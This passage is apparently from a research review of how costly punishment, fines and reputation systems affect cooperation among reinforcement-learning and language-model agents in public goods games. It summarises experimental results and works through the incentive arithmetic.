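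In appendices to the 2023 preprint, Dasgupta and Musolesi report similar results for populations of up to 30 agents. They also found that cooperation broke down when agents could see reputations while deciding whom to punish. They conclude that punishment works better when it responds to what an agent has just done than to its longer record.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

Schmid and colleagues have the target supply the punisher's reward, so no one else has to provide it and the group loses no reward overall. In their game, an agent chooses its own move and, at the same time, names a move to penalize. If its partner made that move, the partner loses the amount of the penalty and the agent gains it. Otherwise, there is no penalty.

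Schmid and colleagues tested penalties with independent Q-learners. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, penalties led the agents to cooperate consistently after about 500 rounds. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, the agents were paired at random each round so that they could penalize one another. More than 90% of them cooperated, whereas cooperation stayed low and unstable without penalties. Larger penalties produced more cooperation. In the 64-agent games, about 50 agents ended up both cooperating and choosing defection as the move to penalize.

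But agents in this design can also profit by penalizing cooperators. In the two-player game, each agent earns 1 from mutual cooperation, and the penalty that worked best was 2. If both agents cooperate and choose to penalize defection, neither is penalized. If one of them chooses to penalize cooperation instead, it earns 3 and its partner earns −1. An agent can gain more this way when more of the others cooperate. With 64 agents, about ten penalized cooperation while cooperating themselves, and about four penalized it while defecting.

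Schmid and colleagues analyzed the two-player game and found no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the agents still settled on cooperation because they explored less over time, until almost none of their moves were random. Agents that kept exploring might discover that fining cooperators is profitable. Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus avoids this problem because the simulation gives it only when the target has defected, but someone must then reliably decide what counts as defection.

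### Practicing enforcement on a pointless rule

If agents need to practice punishing defectors, a group might learn enforcement faster when it has more rules to break. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a grid world where agents gather berries. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time. A berry was worth 4 points, but one color was poisonous. When an agent ate a poisonous berry, its rewards did not change for 100 steps, but after that it earned only 1 point per berry.

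Agents could fire a beam that took 35 points from the target and 20 from the shooter. The experiment compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, firing the beam always lost the shooter 20 points.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others. An agent that hit such a marked agent gained 15 points overall.
- With two taboos, the same happened to agents that ate a certain harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule".

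Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect too long after they ate it. With a taboo, they did learn. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. Eating a 4-point berry isn't worthwhile once the chance of losing 35 points for it exceeds about 11%, but an agent faces that risk only after the others have learned to aim.

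The silly rule sped this up, although it protected nobody. For a stretch in the middle of training, groups with two taboos earned more in total than groups with one, even though each justified hit lowered the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues explain that hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offense, so practice on one rule improves enforcement of the other, whereas agents must learn to avoid each offense separately.

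Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by placing them in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Those trained with two taboos punished marked agents faster and avoided the poison more. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

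Berries were plentiful and an agent that avoided the poison helped itself, so this was not a social dilemma. The experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule, but it doesn't test whether they will give something up for the group. The result fits Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations, where the agents that met the most defectors became the most accurate punishers. It also qualifies the earlier warning that fines can sustain pointless rules, since a pointless rule can be useful as training. A developer could probably get the same benefit by staging offenses during training, without leaving a pointless rule in force afterwards.

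### Building punishment into the agent

Tang and colleagues reject the assumption that punishing brings a reward as unrealistic. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), punishers pay for their fines and get nothing back directly. A fixed procedure decides when they punish:

1. Each agent first trains a defection predictor, a neural network that learns which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network assigns a probability to each possible action. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
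2. The size of the fine depends on how harmful the action is. In a public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that gave nothing received the full fine, one that gave a tenth received 79% of it, and one that gave a fifth received 70%.
3. The agent keeps track of whether its fines are working. It divides time into windows and counts those in which the target's defection neither fell noticeably nor was already close to zero. The chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed in this way.

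Tang and colleagues offer a proof that such agents converge to cooperation in the public goods game. Five agents each hold 1 unit and the pool triples, so each unit contributed returns 0.6 to its contributor. An agent that contributes loses 0.4, and one that doesn't contribute receives a fine f from each of the other four. The learning rule therefore raises the probability of contributing when

3/5 − 1 + 4f > 0, that is, f > 0.1.

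The payoff an agent gives up to fine others does not appear in the condition because it is the same whether or not the agent contributes. This holds only because the agent cannot choose to stop fining. If it could, it would keep that payoff in every round with a defection, which is why the agents in Dong and colleagues' model learned to leave punishment to others. The proof therefore assumes the willingness to punish that other studies try to explain. It also assumes that agents punish every defection. If they punished only half, the fine would have to exceed 0.2.

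In simulations of this game, agents cooperated fully with any fine of 0.3 or more, at every price from 0 to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the price was 0.4 or less. The price can therefore matter when the fine is just above the threshold, although it does not appear in the derivation. Tang and colleagues think a high price makes it harder for agents to learn to cooperate.

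They also compared APC with seven other methods in four grid-world games, and APC did best in all of them. In the coin game, each of two agents gains by picking up any coin but hurts the other if the coin is the other's color. In the snowdrift game, all four agents benefit when one of them clears a pile of snow. The stag hunt rewards agents that hunt together. In the foraging game, some agents can eat a kind of berry, but harvesting it permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries.

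All the competing methods allowed agents to punish, but most of those agents did not learn to do it effectively, even under a method that trained a separate punishing network to maximize the whole group's reward. Two methods added an artificial reward for punishing, but such a reward can be too attractive as well as too small. Under one method, both agents in the coin game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Under Schmid and colleagues' method, agents pursued penalties at the expense of the game itself and earned less than ordinary learners in three of the four games.

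Tang and colleagues then removed parts of APC to see which ones mattered. These are the total rewards from the games:

| Version | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every defection it detects | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Almost all the benefit came from knowing whom to punish. The rule that lowers the chance of punishing made hardly any difference when all the agents used APC, because they soon stopped defecting. The rule saved reward only against opponents that ignored fines.

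The rule also has a drawback against such opponents. Under Tang and colleagues' formula, an agent that always defects faces certain punishment in the first three windows, then a chance of one half, one third, one quarter and so on. With four punishers and their fine of 0.7 in the public goods game, defecting becomes profitable again once the chance of punishment drops below one in seven, which happens in the tenth window. A rival developer could therefore design an agent that endures the early fines and then free rides at a profit.

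The predictor also detects only harm to the observer, not breaches of a shared rule, although unlike Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus it does not need anyone to label offenses. Harm and rule-breaking coincide in a public goods game, but on a platform where agents also compete, an agent might fine a rival merely for outbidding it.

### When cooperators punish automatically

Automatic punishment can also make things worse. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. The temptation to defect was mild, since mutual cooperation yielded 1 and a defector could get 1.1. Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated.

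Zhao and colleagues then made every cooperator fine all its defecting neighbors with a probability of 0.2 in each round. The agents learned only whether to cooperate or defect, so they could avoid the cost of punishing only by defecting. When fines cost the punisher little, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When each fine cost the punisher 0.4, cooperation fell almost to zero for fines of up to 0.62, far below its level without punishment, but jumped to a high level at 0.63.

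Near such thresholds, two runs with identical settings could end differently, one with almost everyone cooperating and the other with almost everyone defecting, depending on whether a compact cluster of cooperators happened to survive the early decline. In runs where cooperation spread, agents had learned to cooperate if at least two of the five agents in their neighborhood, counting themselves, were cooperating, and to defect otherwise. They therefore withheld cooperation from uncooperative neighbors as well as fining them.

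These results are a reason not to introduce a weak fine and strengthen it later if it fails. If imposing the fine lowers the cooperators' own payoffs, a weak fine can drive them out, and a moderate increase may not bring them back.

### What the successes have in common

In every experiment where fines produced cooperation, the designers either rewarded agents for punishing (Dasgupta and Musolesi; Schmid and colleagues; Köster and colleagues) or made punishment automatic (Tang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues). Agents that had to choose whether to give up reward to fine a defector generally learned not to.

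Designers of AI agents can reward punishing, but someone must fund the reward, and there must be a reliable way to identify defectors, perhaps from a public record of past sanctions. The reward must also be large enough to make punishing worthwhile, but not so large that agents prefer punishing to the work they are there to do.

Automatic punishment can still disappear, as in the evolutionary models, if operators remove it from their agents. In Tang and colleagues' five-agent game, a single fine of 0.7 exceeds the 0.4 an agent gains by defecting, so two punishers are enough to keep all five agents contributing. Each operator would prefer to be one of the three whose agents don't punish. If a fourth operator also removes the punishing routine, the last punisher can defect without being fined.

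## Language-model agents given the option to punish each other

Language-model agents start a public goods game with far more knowledge than reinforcement learners do. Their training text includes descriptions of free riding and reports of many of the experiments above, so they don't need thousands of rounds to learn what a fine is for. They also learn less as they play, because the underlying model stays the same. In each round, a program prompts the model with the rules and a record of past rounds, and the model replies with a decision. A fine can therefore change an agent's later behavior only through that record.

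An agent that can predict how people react to an incentive won't necessarily react the same way. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turned 30 classic social experiments into simulations. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting which way a change in conditions would move people's behavior. When groups of agents played the participants, the best score for moving in the right direction was only 0.453. One possible reason is that some agents cooperate under all conditions, so changing the conditions doesn't affect their behavior.

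### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds for the same stakes as in the human experiment. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions, contributed up to 20 tokens and, in the sanctioning group, could spend up to 20 more on fines and rewards.

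The agents could not talk and were renumbered every round, so none could take revenge on a particular punisher. The prompts explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, one that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens, but the other six can cancel that gain by spending less than 1 token each on fines.

The table gives averages per agent per round. The last column is calculated from the payoff rules. Without fines, agents would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so any shortfall must come from fines, which destroy 4 tokens for each one spent.

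| Players | Contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Fines per reward | Earnings | Lost to fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% at the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 11 |
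| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 2 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3 |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models in this experiment. Llama-3.3-70B matched people, while o1-mini mostly joined the group without sanctions and contributed little. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

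People spent more on fines than on rewards, while every model spent more on rewards. GPT-4o hardly fined anyone and earned the most, although Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more. At the other extreme, o3-mini on high effort contributed a fair amount but earned 37 tokens, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. That figure and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

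These results can't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because agents could join the sanctioning group in every run. A side test suggests that Llama's contributions didn't depend on sanctions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the effect of a fine from 3 tokens to 1, Llama's agents contributed 18.8 tokens. When they instead tripled the price of a fine, the agents contributed 18.5. These too were single runs, but if the threat of fines had been keeping contributions up, making fines so much weaker or more expensive should have lowered them.

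The finding about reasoning models is also less clear than the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* implies. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the other models in more than their reasoning. When only the reasoning effort of o3-mini was changed, both contributions and losses from fines rose with effort.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025, and developers have since released far stronger models. None of the studies that follow directly repeats their experiment on newer models, because they used other games or smaller models.

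### Adding fines to a fixed group

Running the same game with and without punishment gives a cleaner measure of its effect. Teo (2026) did this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using the four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open model family, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The stakes matched those of the human game, with fines at the usual 1-to-3 rate.

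| Parameters | Last-round contribution, no fines | With fines | Change | Extra punishment points per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

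Contributions fell slightly at every size. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. This is a demanding standard, since fines made no significant difference in five of Herrmann's 16 cities. Without fines, the models were also still giving between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round, far more than people gave.

The last column of the table shows whom the agents fined. A positive number means that agents who contributed more received more punishment. The number is positive at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so agents of these sizes practiced a form of antisocial punishment. The 1.5- and 14-billion models did so from the first round, before anyone had been fined, so revenge can't explain it. The 7-billion model started by fining low contributors and only later switched to fining high ones.

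Revenge doesn't explain the later rounds either. In people, antisocial punishment is partly a response to being fined in the previous round. In Teo's agents, the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was close to zero at every size (−0.13 to 0.12).

Teo treats the results on aim as provisional because they changed with the wording of the prompt. When the program that read the agents' replies could not interpret one, it recorded a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

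*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used almost the same game with a wider range of models. All twelve were open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, from developers including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The study could test the effect of fines in nine of them. In four of those, fines significantly lowered last-round contributions, in one case by 53% of the endowment, or almost 11 tokens.

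In this experiment, the typical model bought punishment in 97% of its runs and spent 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point destroys 4 tokens, so this spending destroyed 10 tokens per agent, when perfect cooperation would have added only 12. By comparison, people in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups without revenge spent about 1 token a round at first and 0.3 later.

Across 11 models, those that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84). Heavy punishment may have discouraged contributors, but falling contributions could also have led to more punishment, since agents have more reason to fine partners who give less.

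Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. This is only weak evidence that punishing causes the decline, because even in games without fines, one of them gave the full 20 tokens and the other gave 10 in the first and last rounds of every run. They may have been ignoring everything in the game, including the option to punish.

Bin Tareaf's models also had little to gain from punishment. Without fines, eight of the eleven models with complete data still gave at least 78% of their tokens in the last round, whereas people typically end near 15%. Alsobay and colleagues' human players also contributed heavily without fines. In both studies there were few defectors to reform, and each misplaced fine gave a contributor a reason to stop contributing.

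### Rules that agents write for themselves

In these experiments, the researchers gave agents the option to punish. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) examined whether agents would adopt punishment as a rule themselves. Each group had six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Ten groups played a public goods game, ten gathered resources on a grid, and ten traded goods. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group then voted on them without discussion.

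None of the 30 groups proposed that members should pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues compared the groups' rules with rules found by an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and kept the versions that scored well in simulations. The best set for the public goods game required each agent to contribute all 10 of its tokens, spend 1 token on fining anyone who had contributed less, and announce every round that it would contribute fully. On a scale that combined wealth, survival and conflict, groups with these rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own and 0.336 for groups with no rules.

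Counting all 30 groups overstates the evidence, because only the ten public-goods groups had an action designed for punishing. 29 of the 30 groups did adopt penalties for the system to impose, such as a 5% cut in the share of anyone who contributed too little, but no program carried these penalties out, so they worked only as requests. The agents were willing to have defectors punished but never proposed that a member should bear the cost of punishing them. This is the second-order free-rider problem, arising while the rules are being written.

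Niranjani and colleagues credit the punishment rule with much of the search's advantage, but their data give reasons to doubt this. By the measure in their appendix, no agent spent any tokens on fines in any of the 120 public-goods runs, including those under the rule that required fines. The rule may have worked as a threat, since with six players an agent that contributed nothing would gain 7.5 tokens but lose 15 if all five others fined it. But the first rule told every agent to contribute everything, and agents that simply obeyed it would have produced the same result. A run without the punishment rule would have shown whether the threat mattered.

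It is also unclear whether the agents were free to punish. According to the instructions for the search, each agent may take only one action per round and must contribute. If the game enforced both rules, no agent could have fined another.

The rules from the search still worked best after one change to the game, but not after a larger one. During the search, the pool grew by half. When Niranjani and colleagues stopped the pool from growing, groups with the rules from the search scored 0.475, compared with 0.465 for groups that wrote their own. When the pool instead shrank to three quarters of what agents put in, contributing made everyone poorer. Agents with the rules from the search kept contributing and scored 0.477, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536.

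### Populations that copy success

One result in favor of punishment comes from a donor game, in which an agent can give up some of its resources so that another agent receives more. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play this game over several generations, with selection between them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), in its summary of work on the game, reports that costly punishment helped one model's population sustain cooperation.

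Two features of the game may have made punishment easier to use well. Agents deal with each other in pairs, so they know who treated them badly. Selection can also remove bad strategies, since one that fines generous partners should do poorly and leave few successors, whereas Teo's and Bin Tareaf's agents brought the same habits to every game.

Selection can also favor free riders when agents cannot punish. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three social dilemmas and turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one. A simulated population of 512 users then chose which model to use and whether its strategy should be selfish or serve the group, and they tended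 to copy users who had earned more.

When the agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population ended up poor. Each agent could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones, and it had no way to fine anyone. It could respond to free riders only by ceasing to cooperate, which in a group of 64 also hurt every cooperator. The experiment shows how free riders spread when agents have no targeted sanctions, but it did not test whether such sanctions would stop them.

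### Poor aim, and fines that change nothing

The most obvious explanation for the failures is that the agents fined the wrong members, and this is enough to explain the result for Teo's 1.5-billion-parameter model. If its slope of 0.62 refers to the points an agent received from all the others combined, an agent lost about 1.9 tokens in fines for each extra token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it always loses by contributing. An agent in such a group would do best to contribute nothing.

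The 32-billion-parameter model is the better test because its agents did fine low contributors. By the same calculation, each extra token an agent contributed saved it 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 it lost by contributing. Contributions still did not rise in response to this incentive, so better-targeted fines would not have been enough.

Other tests of the same model suggest why. When told what the other three players would give, it matched them about as closely as people do. It also gave 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, in line with the folk theorem. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept giving its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game without working out what follows from the current round. An agent that plays this way won't give more in one round to avoid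 a fine in the next.

The prompts may partly explain this result. In the prompts Teo published, the request for a contribution does not mention fines, and the sample record of past rounds lists each agent's earnings but not the fines it received. If agents in the punishment games saw the same text, they could not have foreseen the first fine, and could have noticed later ones only by checking whether their earnings matched the contributions. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew about the punishment stage in advance and learned their total punishment after each round.

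Models can respond to a penalty described in the prompt. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a simulation called Law in Silico, in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Deterrence over many rounds is harder because an agent must infer the penalty from experience and expect it to recur. A designer could avoid this difficulty by stating in every prompt what the fine is and which behavior triggers it.

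### Reluctance to punish

A second explanation is that developers train language models to be helpful and harmless, which makes them unwilling to hurt other agents. It fits GPT-4o, which almost never fined anyone, and the two Qwen3 models that never did. It would also help explain why all of Guzman Piedrahita's models preferred rewards.

But most of Bin Tareaf's models had been through similar training, and they punished in nearly every run. Reluctance to punish can explain why some groups don't enforce cooperation, but not why contributions fall in groups that punish heavily.

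The reasons agents gave for their decisions suggest that they were partly being cautious. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify these reasons. It identified a wish to avoid retaliation or punishment in about 31% of the sanctioning decisions by the most cooperative models, and moral considerations in about 35%. Agents got new numbers every round, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular agent, and the fear was mostly misplaced. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its choice.

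Comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants would directly test whether that training makes them less willing to fine others. Teo made this comparison for contributions and found that trained assistants gave more at the start of the game, but the published punishment results cover only the trained versions.

If some models do hold back from punishing, designers can instruct an agent to punish, as the search did in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment. They can also give the power to one member. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), only the leader can fine others.

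### Model size and the wording of prompts

Small models might misunderstand the game. Teo's results give this some support, since only the largest model aimed its fines at low contributors throughout. But the effect of punishment on contributions was about as small at 32 billion parameters as at half a billion, and larger in between.

More reasoning doesn't reliably increase cooperation either. Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to think step by step before each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the model's cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. Because nothing else changed, this is stronger evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation than a comparison between different companies' models. But the experiment tested only one small model, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more.

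The name given to a fine can affect contributions as much as the fine itself. Teo tested four names for the same fine: punishment, deduction, fee and points. With the 14-billion model, last-round contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens under "points" to 10.7 under "punishment". That difference of 4.8 tokens is larger than the 2.2 tokens by which fines had lowered contributions in the main test. Contributions were lower with fines than without in 15 of the 16 combinations of name and model, the exception being the 7-billion model with "fees".

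Teo infers from this test that the agents gave less because of what the fines took from them, not because of what the fines were called. The evidence doesn't establish that the losses were the cause, because no run varied the price or strength of the fine, and contributions changed considerably when only the name changed.

Even prompt changes that carry no information can affect how agents behave. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one-sentence rules of behavior to the prompts of agents in a public goods game. Different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could shift the outcome in opposite directions, and moving the same sentence elsewhere in the prompt could change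 its effect.

Prompts also differ in the objective they give agents. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives each player in a public goods game with punishment the sole objective of maximizing its own score, so an agent that free rides there is following its instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the objective open, so their agents' choices reveal more about what each model does by default. When they recast the game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free riding fell from 69% to 46%, though in only one run.

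These effects make it risky to generalize about language models from one prompt. The decline under punishment is less likely to be an accident of wording, since Teo and Bin Tareaf found it separately, with different prompts and mostly different models. Its size in a given system is unknown until someone tests that system's own prompts.

### Stronger models, longer memories and real stakes

All the models in the punishment experiments were small, old or both. Bin Tareaf notes that the results do not establish how the leading models behave, and the one reasoning model in that set had too few runs of the public goods game to draw conclusions from. Stronger models might aim their punishments better and plan around future fines. They might also work out sooner that leaving the punishing to others pays best, just as o1-mini worked out that free riding does. The existing results do not show which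 tendency would be stronger.

The agents also had little chance to learn from being punished. Guzman Piedrahita's and Bin Tareaf's agents saw only the last five rounds, and no agent remembered anything from one game to the next. People in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's experiment earned more with punishment than without it only in the 50-round games. An agent that kept notes for months might learn enough to benefit too, but it might also hold grudges, which were pointless in these games because the agents' identifying numbers changed every round.

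The agents also could not spend their tokens on anything outside the game. A fine works only on an agent that gives weight to what it loses, and a model with no stated objective may give no weight to game tokens. Agents that spend an owner's money, or that an operator will shut down if they earn too little, would have a clearer reason to avoid being fined, but also a clearer reason not to pay to fine others.

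Most of the games also did not let agents talk to each other. Among Alsobay and colleagues' human players, being able to talk was the best predictor of whether fines helped. Teo's agents had no way to agree on what deserved a fine, and the 14-billion-parameter model kept fining the members who gave the most.

Finally, each of the punishment games filled its groups with copies of one model. If that model tended to free ride, so did the agents meant to punish free riders, and if it tended to contribute, there was hardly anyone to punish. On an open platform, agents from different developers will interact. The most useful experiment would put one o1-mini agent in a group with six agents that always contribute and always fine defectors, and measure whether o1-mini starts to contribute.

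## How public information about defection helps and harms

In most of the games so far, every player could see what each of the others had contributed. Agents on an open platform may see only part of this information, or see inaccurate information. Accurate information can also do harm, because agents that see others free ride may start to do the same.

### What a punisher has to know

A punisher must know who defected, and it also helps to know who has already punished the defector. Suppose each of the three contributors in the four-player game would spend 5 tokens to fine the defector 15, but can't see what the other two do. If all three pay, the defector loses 45 tokens, when a single fine would have been enough, and the group as a whole loses 60. If each contributor instead pays with probability one half to reduce this waste, the defector escapes one time in eight and is still fined more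 than once half the time.

An agent that sees one member harm another needs to know whether the harm was a just punishment. Fining a member that kept its tokens supports cooperation, but fining one that contributed undermines it. An observer that sees the fine but not the target's contribution can't tell which happened, and may punish the punisher by mistake.

Under public monitoring, all agents see the same record of who did what, accurate or not. Under private monitoring, each agent has only its own observations and doesn't know what the others saw. An agent that punishes a defector can therefore look like a defector itself to any agent that missed the original defection.

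### Personal experience and public labels

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies a community whose members keep changing partners. One of its two main results is that the community can sustain cooperation even though each agent knows only what has happened to itself. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain how this works in the prisoner's dilemma. A player whose partner defects then defects against every later partner. Those partners do the same, so news of the first defection spreads through further defections.

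If one agent in a community of 100 starts to defect and partners change at random every round, defection spreads to about half the agents after six rounds and nearly all after nine. The prospect of this collapse can deter the first defection, but the collapse is the least selective way to withdraw cooperation, since almost everyone it harms is innocent. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise. With noise, a single accidental defection could set off the same collapse.

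In Kandori's other result, each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a fixed rule. These labels let a community sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. An agent in the community of 100 can check its partner's label before it acts, so it can punish the one defector and keep cooperating with the other 98.

### Telling a punishment from a defection

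Labels work only if the rule for updating them treats punishers fairly. Image scoring and standing are two update rules for games in which agents meet in pairs and one can help the other. Under image scoring, an agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever its partner was. Agents help only partners with good scores.

But image scoring also lowers the scores of agents that refuse to help a defector. In the earlier example based on Panchanathan and Boyd's model, such an agent saves 2 tokens by refusing, but it loses help worth 6 if its lower score leads even one other agent to refuse it. A self-interested agent therefore has a reason not to punish defectors.

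Under the standing rule, an agent loses its good reputation only if it refuses to help a partner in good standing, so it can refuse to help a defector without losing it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations used a similar score, which rose when an agent fined a defector and fell when it fined a cooperator.

Standing requires more information than image scoring, because an observer must know the partner's standing as well as what the agent did. Under private monitoring, this can lead to a chain of mistakes. Suppose agent A cheats someone, so B refuses to help A. Agent C sees the refusal but doesn't know what A did. C thinks B has wronged an agent in good standing, and so refuses to help B. Everyone who knew about A now regards C as an offender. A public label prevents such disagreements because all agents see the same standing, even if it is wrong.

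A cooperating punisher is easier to judge, because its contribution and its fine are separate acts. These are four possible entries in a public record of one round of the four-player game:

| Contribution | Fine it imposed | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Free rode, or withdrew in protest |
| 20 | None | Cooperated but did not punish |
| 20 | 15, on a member that gave 0 | Cooperated and punished a defector |
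| 20 | 15, on a member that gave 20 | Cooperated but punished a cooperator, at least in this round |

An observer would have to look at earlier rounds, and perhaps the rounds before those, to tell a protest from free riding. It can judge most fines from the contributions in the same round, except fines for older offenses, such as failing to help pay for a fine in the previous round. A platform can remove most of this doubt by requiring each fine to name the offense it punishes.

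### What a wrong record does to the incentive

Public records can be wrong. Suppose that all four players contribute, but that each contribution has a probability e of appearing in the record as zero. Whenever the record lists a member as a defector, the others spend 5 tokens to take 15 from it. A defector always loses the 15, while a contributor loses it only when the record is wrong. Defecting gains 12 tokens before fines, so with a fine of F tokens a contributor ends up ahead of a defector by

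(1 − e)F − 12.

If the record also lists defectors as contributors at the same rate, the advantage falls to (1 − 2e)F − 12. The table shows the effects of different error rates. Its last column assumes errors in both directions, and the others assume that the only errors are missing contributions.

| Error rate | Rounds in which a contributor pays a fine | Group's average loss per round | Advantage of contributing, fine of 15 | Fine needed to deter | Fine needed if errors go both ways |
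|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| 5% | 19% | 4 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 34% | 8 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 15 |
| 20% | 59% | 16 | 0.0 | 15 | 20 |

A 10% error rate halves the advantage of contributing, and a 20% rate removes it. Doubling the fine to 30 tokens raises the advantage at a 10% error rate from 1.5 tokens to 15, but it also doubles the group's average loss to 16 tokens a round. That loss is a third of the 48 tokens the group gains by cooperating.

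Permanent withdrawal does much worse because a single mistake can trigger it. At a 10% error rate, cooperation would last about three rounds on average, and the group would then lose all 48 tokens in every later round.

Mistaken fines also make up a larger share of the total as cooperation improves. If half the members defect and the record misses 10% of contributions, about one in eleven of the members listed as defectors actually contributed. If only 5% defect, about two thirds of those listed actually contributed. A punisher that understands this has less reason to trust the record as defection becomes rarer, but if it stops punishing, members can again gain by defecting.

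Agents can make the record more accurate by pooling their own observations. Suppose three agents each misread a partner's contribution 10% of the time, independently of one another. A majority will then be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Agents running on the same model would gain less from pooling, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### People who punish on faulty records

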